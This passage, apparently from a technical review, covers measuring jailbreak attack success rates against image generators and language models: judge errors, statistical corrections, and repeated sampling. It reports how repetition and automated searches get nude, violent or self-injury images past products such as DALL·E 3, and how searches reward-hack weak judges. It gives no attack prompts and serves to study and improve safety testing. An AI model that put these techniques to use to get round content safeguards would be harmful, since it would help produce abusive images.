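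Comparing categories of harm is just as difficult. On DALL·E 3, the judge used by Kharlapenko and colleagues classified 69.9% of prompts for hateful or dehumanising images as successful, and 1.8% of those for self-injury. The two searches used different criteria and scenarios. They also used different language models to write the prompts, because the usual model's prompts had produced too few self-injury violations. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If the goals in each category came from real users' requests, the comparison would at least show which kind of failure is more common in ordinary use.

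Even when two attack success rates estimate the same quantity, a judge that makes different errors on the two systems can make the measured rates differ when the true rates are equal.

### Trying again

The same prompt can produce a different picture each time, because an image generator starts from random noise, as *SPOT* (2026) explains. Each repetition is therefore another chance for the attacker. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Hence

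probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 3 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 99% | almost 100% |

The number 392 comes from a real experiment on a language model. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with an established attack, GCG, on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. For their own attack, they generated eight responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 responses, and counted the request as a success if the highest-scoring response passed the judge. For GCG, they generated one response per request. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success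 per try would succeed 98% of the time with 392 tries and 1% of the time with one. The two reported rates therefore can't show which attack is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every randomness setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random.

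An average can hide this because it doesn't show how the chances are spread across requests. Suppose that on one system 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, while on another every request succeeds 20% of the time. Both systems average 20% on a single try. After 49 tries per request, at least one try will have succeeded for 20% of requests on the first system and for nearly 100% on the second. More random settings made some requests less likely to succeed, but they also raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough over many tries.

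For the same reason, putting an average success rate into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests that have never succeeded is then approximately

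C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. This falls much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, for example, the average chance is 1%, but most requests are almost hopeless and a few are fairly easy. The exact version of the formula gives a success rate of about 31% after 392 tries, against 98% if every request had the same 1% chance.

Repetition alone can rival an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses very random. For 0.83 of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in the earlier study had reached 0.88 on that model with about 50 tries, and many of the others were below 0.6. The judges were not identical, so 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable. Still, asking the original question 50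 times appears to work better than many of the purpose-built attacks.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a similar result at the default setting of a popular program for running open models. According to their strictest judge, none of 50 unmodified requests succeeded on Llama 2 with one response each, but half did with 100 responses each, though an informal check by hand put that second figure nearer 42%. They also showed that the number of tries can decide which attack wins. On Vicuna, another open language model, an attack based on rewriting beat another, DeepInception, by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses and DeepInception got one. When both could collect at most five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The second test also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of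 responses may not account for the whole reversal.

All these results come from text systems, so the figures should not be carried over to image generators. But the arithmetic still applies, and when the success rate is low, generating the usual three images per prompt nearly triples it. How quickly the rate rises with more images depends on how the chance of success varies across prompts on the particular product. A developer can measure this by repeating a sample of prompts many times and plotting the success rate against the number of tries.

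### How far chance could move the result

A test covers only a sample of the attacks it represents, so a second test of the same system would probably give a somewhat different rate. If the true rate is r and the n tries are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(r(1 − r)/n). With five successes in 100 tries, the estimate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. (This uses the interval formula from *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, which behaves better at low rates than simply adding and subtracting two standard errors.)

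Zero successes are the case most likely to mislead, because the standard error calculated from a measured rate of zero is also zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very surprising. The chance of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A developer who sees no violating images in 300 independent tries can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above about 1%. Ruling out anything above 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean tries.

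The remaining 1% may still be a large risk. If each try had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test in which all 300 tries fail is compatible with that 1% success rate.

The formulas for the interval and for zero successes both assume independent tries, but in an adaptive search each prompt builds on earlier results. A hundred successes may therefore be one weakness found a hundred times. A search stuck on one bad idea can also fail 1,000 times without testing much of the product, so 3/n is not an upper bound on the success rate of a different search.

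Survey statisticians face a similar problem when people from the same household tend to give similar answers. By their formula, n items in equal groups of m carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items, where ρ measures how alike the items in a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). If RISE's 13.33% on DALL·E 3 came from 500 independent prompts, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. If the 500 prompts instead comprised 100 from each of five strategies, with a modest ρ of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 46 independent prompts, and the margin would be nearly 10 points. The true ρ is unknown, so these figures are only illustrative.

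*Cortex* treats an entire adaptive attack, with its fixed budget, as a single trial. A developer would therefore run the whole search several times from scratch to see how much the final rates differ. If a test has many separate goals, resampling whole goals instead of individual attempts gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

Uneven effort distorts the rate as well as the margin of error. Suppose a search makes 90 attempts at one goal and succeeds 45 times, then makes 10 attempts at another and never succeeds. Pooling the attempts gives 45%, while averaging the two goals' rates gives 25%. Adaptive programs tend to make more attempts where they are already succeeding, which raises the pooled figure. The final stage of RISE does this deliberately, so its 13.33% describes an attacker who concentrates on what works. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is not the success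 rate of a typical strategy.

### What has to accompany the number

Nguyen et al. and Chouldechova et al. both give recommendations for reporting. The items below adapt those recommendations to image generators and are shown with what Kharlapenko et al. provide for the 13.33% result on DALL·E 3.

| Item | RISE on DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Success criterion, and who applies it | Explicit female nudity, confirmed by people |
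| Unit and counting rule | Prompts; one violating image in three is enough |
| Goals and how the testers chose them | One category, usually starting from three to five scenarios |
| Target system and settings | The commercial product, through its API |
| Attacker's access and budget | Outputs only; 2,500 calls to develop strategies, then 1,500 to use them |
| Selection and stopping | The best five strategies, with more calls for those that keep scoring well |
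| Judge's error rates | Measured against human labels |
| Baseline with unmodified requests | Not in the main results |
| Uncertainty | No interval in the main results; repeated runs only on the open generator |

The baseline takes little work to add, but it is easy to leave out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which counts individual responses, pairs each attack success rate with the rate of unsafe responses to the same requests before anyone modifies them. A fair baseline also needs the same number of tries as the attack, so if the attack gets three images per prompt, the unmodified request should get three as well.

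No single counting rule suits every reader, so the most useful record is a log of the goal, prompt, settings and verdict for every attempt, including blocked requests. With a complete log, anyone can convert a per-prompt rate into a per-image rate in a few minutes. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate the published rates.

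## How do a judge's errors distort the measured rate?

Suppose an attack program produces 1,000 images and 20 of them violate policy, so the true success probability, a, is 2%. The judge has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 5%. It therefore flags 14 of the 20 violating images and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, 63 in all. The tester reports an attack success rate of 6.3%, more than three times the true figure, and 49 of the 63 reported successes are false alarms.

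On average over many such tests, as Chouldechova and colleagues set out,

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The first term counts the violations the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. When failures are rare, 1 − a is close to 1, so the measured rate includes nearly the whole FPR. With this judge, a perfectly safe product would score 5%, and one that failed on every attack would score 70%. Because all true rates fall within this narrower range when measured, improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer halves a from 4% to 2%, the measured rate falls only from 7.6% to 6.3%.

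The same judge can also make a product look safer than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate that the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of a = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), or about 14% here. Below that point the measured rate is too high, which tends to count against well-defended products. Above it the measured rate is too low, which tends to favour badly defended ones. At a true rate of 50%, the measured rate would be 37.5%.

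A larger test doesn't help, because it only estimates the wrong quantity more precisely. With 10,000 images instead of 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval around 6.3% would run from 5.8% to 6.8%, which still excludes the true rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and found that such intervals almost never contained the true rate except where the two errors cancelled out.

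### Equal systems, unequal scores

Measured rates put systems in the right order if the judge makes the same errors on all of them, but can put them in the wrong order if its errors differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

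The judge's error rates can be calculated from those figures. When a is 0.5, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, and the measured rate is the average of TPR and FPR. An accuracy of 0.8 therefore means that TPR − FPR = 0.6 on both systems, and TPR + FPR is twice the measured rate.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPR + FPR | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| TPR − FPR | 0.60 | 0.60 |
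| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The judge flags system B's outputs more readily, so it has fewer misses and more false alarms on them. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of error equally.

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several examples of this problem from tests of language models. One team's judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A judge's error rate can also differ between attack methods. Some methods add strings of nonsense to a request, which may lead the model to invent things that a judge mistakes for real compliance. Another team's judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

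### Working backwards to the true rate

If the tester knows TPR and FPR, solving the formula for a gives

estimated a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the opening example it gives (0.063 − 0.05) / 0.65, which is the correct 2%. But a tester has to estimate the FPR from human-labelled images, and a small mistake there matters a great deal:

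| FPR the tester assumes | Estimated a |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% |
| 0.06 | 0.5% |
| 0.07 | −1.1% |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed FPR can make an alarming result look reassuring, or the reverse, and an error of two points can produce an impossible estimate. The TPR matters far less, since assuming 0.60 or 0.80 instead of 0.70 moves the estimate only to 2.4% or 1.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a related method. A small error in the TPR has a / (1 − a) times the effect of an equal error in the FPR, and the same ratio holds for Rogan-Gladen. When a is 2%, an error in the FPR has 49 times the effect of an equal error in the TPR.

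A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include this uncertainty. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, the one Lee and colleagues recommend has a standard error of

√[ M(1 − M)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/h + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/v ] / (TPR − FPR),

where M is the measured rate, n is the number of images the judge scored, and h and v are the numbers of harmless and violating images in the calibration set. Suppose that the judge has scored 10,000 images, and that the calibration set has 200 harmless images and 100 violating ones. The margin of error is then about 4.6 points either way, so the estimate of 2% is compatible with anything from zero to 6.6%. About 97% of the variance comes from the 200 harmless images, and scoring another million would hardly narrow the interval. Raising h to 2,000 would cut the margin to 1.6 points.

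Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies errors in the numerator, especially for a poor judge. If the judge's TPR is only 10 points above its FPR, every such error grows tenfold.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the rate this judge would report for a system exactly at the limit, then lower it to allow for chance and for uncertainty about TPR and FPR. A limit of 5% becomes 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.05, or 8.25%. With the smaller calibration set, the allowance lowers the passing mark to about 5.8% (for a 5% risk of passing a system exactly at the limit). The product measured at 6.3% fails, even though its true rate is well under the limit. With 2,000 harmless images in the calibration set, the mark rises to 7.3% and the product passes. If the tester knew TPR and FPR exactly, the mark would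 be 7.8%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate them the "oracle gap".

### Is the judge worth using?

Anyone who has paid people to label 300 images could skip the judge and use the labels directly. In the example, labelling a random 300 of the attack images gives a margin of about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the margin that Rogan-Gladen gives with the same number of labels. (The simple formula is only a rough guide here, since the sample would contain about six violations.)

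Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. It is most likely to do better when the true rate is near 50%, and much less likely when failures are rare. At a true rate of 2% and a TPR of 70%, the judge would need an FPR below 1% to do better, even with unlimited verdicts. They also tested seven language-model judges on a benchmark where people choose between two chatbots' answers. None beat human labels alone, although one judge did on an easier benchmark.

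Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. The tester takes a random sample of the test's own outputs, and both people and the judge score it. In the improved version, PPI++,

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people find eight violations among 300 images, or 2.7%. The judge flags 8.0% of the same images but only 6.3% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more violations than usual. The weight λ sets how much to correct for this difference, and PPI++ chooses it to minimize the variance of the estimate. For this judge λ is about 0.2, so the estimate drops to 2.3%. The original PPI always sets λ to 1 and would give 1.0%. With a useless judge, the best λ is close to zero, so PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels and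 avoids the extreme instability of Rogan-Gladen.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, provided the labelled items are a random sample of the test and the judge is imperfect. On real comparisons between chatbots, with labels for a tenth of the 400 to 500 items, the average width of the 90% intervals was 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen, on a 100-point scale.

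PPI++ improves more on human labels alone when the judge's verdicts follow the human ones more closely. In the 2% example, the judge reduces the variance by about 14%, equivalent to adding nearly 50 labels to the 300, which is a modest gain from 10,000 verdicts. Shen and colleagues gain a little more by estimating a, TPR and FPR together while restricting the last two to ranges the labels support. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% on their text data, or about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence, but it introduces a small bias.

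### Borrowed calibration

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen, unlike PPI, stays unbiased when the base rate of the calibration set is much higher than that of the test. Testers often create this difference by adding violating images to the calibration set, because a random sample would contain very few. In the set of 200 harmless and 100 violating images, people label 33.3% as violating and the judge flags 26.7%. PPI adds this 6.7-point difference to the 6.3% that the judge flags in the test, which gives 13%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 2%, because it uses only the TPR and FPR, which don't depend on the proportion of violating images.

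Reusing one calibration of a judge for every product relies on Lee and colleagues' assumption that the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. The two-system example violates that assumption. Correcting both systems with A's error rates gives the right rate for A, 50%, but gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, for B. The correction therefore widens the false gap between them from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. He compared two language models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that lay entirely below zero. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence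 but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, which needs labelled answers from each model anyway, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at about 15 points, and its interval missed the true value.

On mathematics questions, the judge's performance did not differ significantly between the two models, but shared calibration still produced a 9-point gap between them when they were practically equal. Fiedler advises testers to report TPR − FPR and its uncertainty for every system, and to weaken their claims when this value is low or differs between systems. A developer who follows this advice when comparing two versions of an image generator needs to label images from both.

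### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision. In the opening example, 14 of the 63 flagged images are real violations, so precision is 22% and the adjusted rate is 1.4%. The true rate is 2%. The adjustment removes all 49 false alarms but does nothing about the six violations the judge missed, since

measured rate × precision = TPR × a.

Dividing the result by the TPR would restore the missing part.

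The image judge in *VisualErase* (2026), a study of methods for removing a concept from an image generator, was more precise than complete. The researchers tuned it to avoid false alarms because they wanted to count only recognisable explicit content. In their test, it caught 15 violating images, missed four and flagged none of the 64 harmless ones. Its precision was 100%, so multiplying the measured rate of 18% by precision doesn't change it, although 23% of the images were violating.

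Kharlapenko and colleagues use the precision adjustment for most of their results outside nudity, and it changes some of them substantially. On Google's Nano Banana 2, the judge counted 54.9% of prompts as successes for graphic violence and 50.5% for self-injury. After adjustment the rates are 20.9% and 47.0%, because most of the images flagged for violence were false alarms, while very few of those flagged for self-injury were. A developer relying on the raw rates would have worked on graphic violence first, even though self-injury has the higher adjusted rate. The adjusted rates are still rough, because the adjustment applies a precision measured on single images to a success rate measured on prompts with three images each, and a prompt with two flagged images has two chances of containing a real violation.

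The adjustment can also reverse a comparison between attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models, includes an attack called Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate but the lowest rate after multiplying by precision. The researchers had people label only responses that a judge had already flagged, since almost all the others were refusals. This saved a lot of work, but it means an attack whose successes the judge tends to miss would look weak both before and after the adjustment.

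To count the misses, someone has to label some of the unflagged images too. Then

a = measured rate × precision + (1 − measured rate) × share of unflagged images that violate.

In the example, this is 1.4% plus 0.6%, or the full 2%. The second term is hard to estimate because only six of the 937 unflagged images are violations, so a random sample of 300 would contain about two. A tester can estimate it more precisely by sampling more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold, as long as the calculation gives each of them correspondingly less weight.

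### Why a search spoils the calibration

A judge's false positive rate (FPR) is an average over a collection of harmless images, and a search changes that collection. Suppose 5% of a generator's harmless images resemble violations, and the judge flags 62% of those and 2% of the rest. The overall FPR is 5%. If a search program uses this judge as its reward and learns to produce the lookalikes until they make up half of the harmless images, the FPR rises to 32%, even though the judge has not changed.

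If 2% of the search's images are real violations and the TPR is still 70%, the measured rate is about 33%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the original FPR of 5% raises the estimate to 43%, even further from the true 2%. A confidence interval built from the original calibration set would not reflect this error.

Harmless lookalikes are common. *VisualErase* lists armour, puppets, blurred patches and fully covered people among the harmless things that trigger NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector. Kharlapenko and colleagues found an extreme case when they reproduced the curiosity-driven attack on an open generator. The judge used to train the attack classified every output as a success, while their improved judge classified none as successful.

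Judges that score text can also do badly on the outputs of attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated 6,642 responses from five attacks on four language models. Four established safety judges, which had agreed well with people on ordinary validation sets, did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. Changing the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem, and people didn't rate the responses as more harmful as the attacks continued optimising. The result overstates how bad the judges are on a whole test, because the researchers kept only responses that another judge had flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate.

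Adding more judges does not reliably correct these errors. In the same study, when all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining one could be right as little as 17% of the time. If a search has learned to exploit an error that the judges share, they will agree on the wrong label for the outputs it finds.

Generating several images per prompt has a similar effect even without any learning. If each harmless image has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% for three harmless images and 92% for 50. A tester who counts a prompt as successful if any of its images is flagged therefore needs error rates for whole prompts, because the FPR for single images greatly understates how often a harmless set of images is counted as a success.

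Calibration images should come from the search being measured. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images from different products, categories and stages of their own pipeline, and their judge's precision still varied between stages. On the labelled nudity images from DALL·E 3, precision was 67%. Reviewers confirmed only 44% of the prompts the judge counted as successes while the strategies were evolving, and 55% once the search had settled on the best ones. On Leonardo.ai, which has much weaker defences, they confirmed 87%. Some of this variation comes from counting prompts instead of images, and some from real violations being more common in some runs, since that alone raises precision.

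The safest procedure is to finish the search, freeze its strategies, generate a fresh batch of images and draw the calibration sample from that batch at random. Labellers should see both flagged and unflagged images, without the judge's verdicts. Labels that were used to write the judge's criteria or choose its threshold can't also measure its errors fairly, because the judge has already been tuned to them. If the tester then improves the judge and reruns the search against it, the search may find new mistakes, so the old error rates no longer apply.

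## How accurate are the judges used in practice?

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the judges most often used in earlier red-teaming of image generators. Their test set had about 1,300 human-labelled images, and only explicit violations counted, so flagging a borderline image was a false alarm.

The team compared these labels with the verdicts of five judges. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. CLIP-NSFW and Q16 are small classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and InternVL2 is an open vision-language model. The fifth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received strict written criteria and scored each image from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.7. For nudity, three of the judges did as follows:

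| Product (violating images / all labelled images) | NudeNet: precision / recall | InternVL2: precision / recall | Gemini: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (53 / 189) | 67% / 8% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 70% |
| Nano Banana Pro (26 / 164) | 60% / 12% | 19% / 88% | 51% / 73% |
| GPT-Image-2 (21 / 64) | 71% / 24% | 33% / 95% | 68% / 71% |
| Nano Banana 2 (22 / 87) | 17% / 5% | 29% / 95% | 56% / 91% |

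NudeNet missed at least three-quarters of the violating images on every product. InternVL2 found most of them, but roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of its flags were wrong. Gemini was clearly the best of the three, though between a third and a half of its flags were wrong.

The published precision and recall also give approximate counts for all five judges on DALL·E 3:

| Judge | Violating images flagged (of 53) | Other images flagged (of 136) | TPR | FPR |
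|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37 | 18 | 70% | 13% |
| InternVL2 | 42 | 78 | 79% | 57% |
| Q16 | 30 | 81 | 57% | 60% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 6 | 18 | 11% | 13% |
| NudeNet | 4 | 2 | 8% | 1% |

Q16 and CLIP-NSFW flagged violating and non-violating images at about the same rate, so their verdicts on this set were no better than chance. Q16's poor result is partly due to misuse. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies it only to subjects other than nudity, because it was trained on inappropriate content in general.

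The comparison favours Gemini in two ways. Kharlapenko and colleagues used human labels to choose Gemini's threshold but kept the older judges' thresholds from earlier papers. They also selected images for the main nudity set by Gemini's score and labelled additional high-scoring images. Violations with low Gemini scores are therefore under-represented, which inflates Gemini's recall relative to what it would be on all the images the search produced.

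The extra high scorers also raise Gemini's measured FPR. The counts from the GPT-Image-2 sample imply an FPR of about 16%, but Gemini flagged only 2.32% of prompts during the first stage of the search on that product. The FPR across all attempts must therefore have been far below 16%, so a tester should not use the sample's figure in a correction formula.

### Easy pictures and hard ones

On the weakly defended Leonardo.ai, NudeNet's recall was 55% and its precision 88%. A likely reason for the difference from stricter products is that they block the plain nudity a detector like NudeNet recognises, so the violations that get through are mostly ones it would miss. If so, validating a judge on an undefended generator would be weak evidence of how it performs on a well-defended product.

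Detectors can miss many images even when the nudity is obvious. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on images chosen for their clear nudity. The detector found at least one exposed body part in only 58% to 73% of them, depending on their source. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* found that classifiers, including general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual images.

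*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with the consensus of two annotators on 400 generated images. The classifiers agreed with the consensus on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, and the researchers used the one with the highest agreement as their judge. This was a sensible way to choose, but an agreement rate doesn't distinguish unsafe images the classifier missed from safe images it wrongly flagged.

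Papers that use the same judge can configure it differently, so they could report different success rates for the same images. *AEGIS* (2026) counts an attack as successful if NudeNet reports any of a list of exposed body parts with a confidence above 0.5, and the list includes some whose exposure isn't explicit nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* sets NudeNet's threshold at 0.8 because lower settings produce too many false alarms.

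Even Gemini was inaccurate on categories other than nudity. On 433 labelled images from DALL·E 3, its precision was between 47% and 53% for hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence, so about half of its flags were wrong. Its recall was 84% for violence and hate but only 37% for suicide. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 38% to 55% and cut recall from 75% to 55%.

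### A search learns what its judge rewards

A weak judge does more damage inside a search than on a fixed set of images, because the search drifts towards the judge's mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested for this reward hacking by rescoring the outputs of three older methods with Gemini:

| Method | Success by its usual judge | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 100% | 0% |
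| FGPI-style | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images from 990 calls (0.3%) |

The FGPI row is the cleanest comparison because both figures count prompts. In the RPG-RT row, the denominator changes, which exaggerates the drop. It also changes in the curiosity-driven row, but this hardly matters because if no images succeed, no prompts do either.

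NudeNet, which judged the 52% result in the RPG-RT row, raised hardly any false alarms on the labelled DALL·E 3 images. But RPG-RT made 30 calls for each of its 33 prompts. If every call returned an image, and one flagged image was enough for success, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce at least one false alarm for about 36% of prompts, or 12 of the 33. That number would be lower if some calls were blocked, and higher if the search was rewarded for finding images that NudeNet wrongly flags.

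Rescoring showed that the old judges were wrong about these images. To test whether they had also misdirected the search, the researchers kept each training procedure but replaced its reward with Gemini's verdicts. Against a leniently moderated open generator, the share of images that Gemini counted as violating rose from 0% to 13.0% for the curiosity-driven method and from 2.9% to 8.3% for the FGPI-style one. For RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, it rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. An untrained FGPI-style prompt writer had scored 2.5%, so training on the old reward had added perhaps one or two violating images in 375.

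These gains probably overstate the improvement, because Gemini both trained the attackers and scored them.

### Were the older results wrong?

The published claims were much higher. Cao and colleagues reported that RPG-RT succeeded at least twice as often as other methods on commercial services including DALL·E 3. Xu et al. (2025) introduced FGPI in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models Through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* and reported over 90% success within five rounds. No published reply to the rescoring from either team had surfaced by early December 2026.

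Xu et al. state that their code and data for FGPI are publicly available, but Kharlapenko and colleagues say they found nothing usable. The fall from 73.3% to 6.7% therefore applies to Kharlapenko and colleagues' imitation of the method.

Reproductions of some other methods look sound. On open generators, the researchers' version of RPG-RT reached a 75% success rate, against a published 77%, and their versions of SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt came within four points of the published rates. On DALL·E 3, neither human reviewers nor the attacks' own judges found any successes for the latter three, so a bad judge can't explain these failures. The attacks may never have worked on DALL·E 3, or OpenAI may have tightened its defences since the papers came out.

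Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that judging errors, reward hacking and reliance on seed prompts account for most of the 30–50% success rates in recent papers on well-defended products. The rescored outputs support the claim about judging errors, because only the judge changed. A new run that finds no successful attacks is much weaker evidence that the original result was wrong, because the provider keeps updating the product.

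### What human review removes and what it misses

For their own method, RISE, Kharlapenko and colleagues had people review the images that Gemini flagged for nudity. In the final stage of the search, the share of successful prompts fell by a third or more on each product:

| Product | Success by Gemini | Success after human review | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% | 55% |
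| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% | 60% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% | 65% |

Almost half of the apparent successes on DALL·E 3 disappeared, even though this judge had strict criteria and a threshold chosen with human labels. The ranking of the products did not change.

Reviewing only flagged images can lower a success rate but never raise it, because nobody looks for the violations the judge missed. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried different thresholds on a slightly different set of 177 DALL·E 3 images, 53 of them violating. Their results imply roughly these counts:

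| Threshold | Images to review | Violations among them | Violations nobody would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 51 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 83 | 48 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 48 |

At 0.7, the threshold for the reported results, reviewers would never see 12 of the 53 violations. Reviewing everything above 0.5 would mean about 32 more images and would leave only two unseen. (The collapse at 0.8 also shows how risky it is to copy a threshold without testing it.)

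The human-reviewed rate of 13.33% for DALL·E 3 is therefore probably too low by the researchers' own standard. If Gemini caught 70% to 77% of successful prompts, as it did with images in the two labelled sets, the full rate would be roughly 17% to 19%. The correction could be smaller, because a prompt with several violating images gives Gemini several chances to catch one. It could also be larger, because the additional high-scoring images in the labelled sets suggest that Gemini's real recall was lower.

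Misses also affect comparisons between products. Gemini's recall was 91% on Nano Banana 2 but about 70% on the other two products, so human review of flagged images may have missed a smaller share of Nano Banana 2's failures. But the 91% comes from only 22 violating images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 97%.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of images that lead vision-language models to write harmful text, used a better sampling plan. A human annotator labelled 250 responses from both sides of the judge's threshold, with more taken from near it, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole test. Using the human labels instead of the judge's would raise the success rate in three of the four test conditions, by up to 7.2 percentage points, and lower it by 3.4 points in the fourth. The increases came from violations the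 judge hadn't flagged, so a review of flagged responses alone would have missed them. The study's main rankings did not change.

### From 1% to 59% for the same attack

Ma and colleagues scored AdvPIE separately with Gemma (which also guided the search), LLaVA Guard and SafeSearch, Google's commercial image checker.

| Generator | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.71% | 49.64% | 1.21% |
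| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 32.52% | 23.61% | 0.59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 30.45% | 24.73% | 0.11% |
| Stable Diffusion commercial API | 50.45% | 38.00% | 1.15% |

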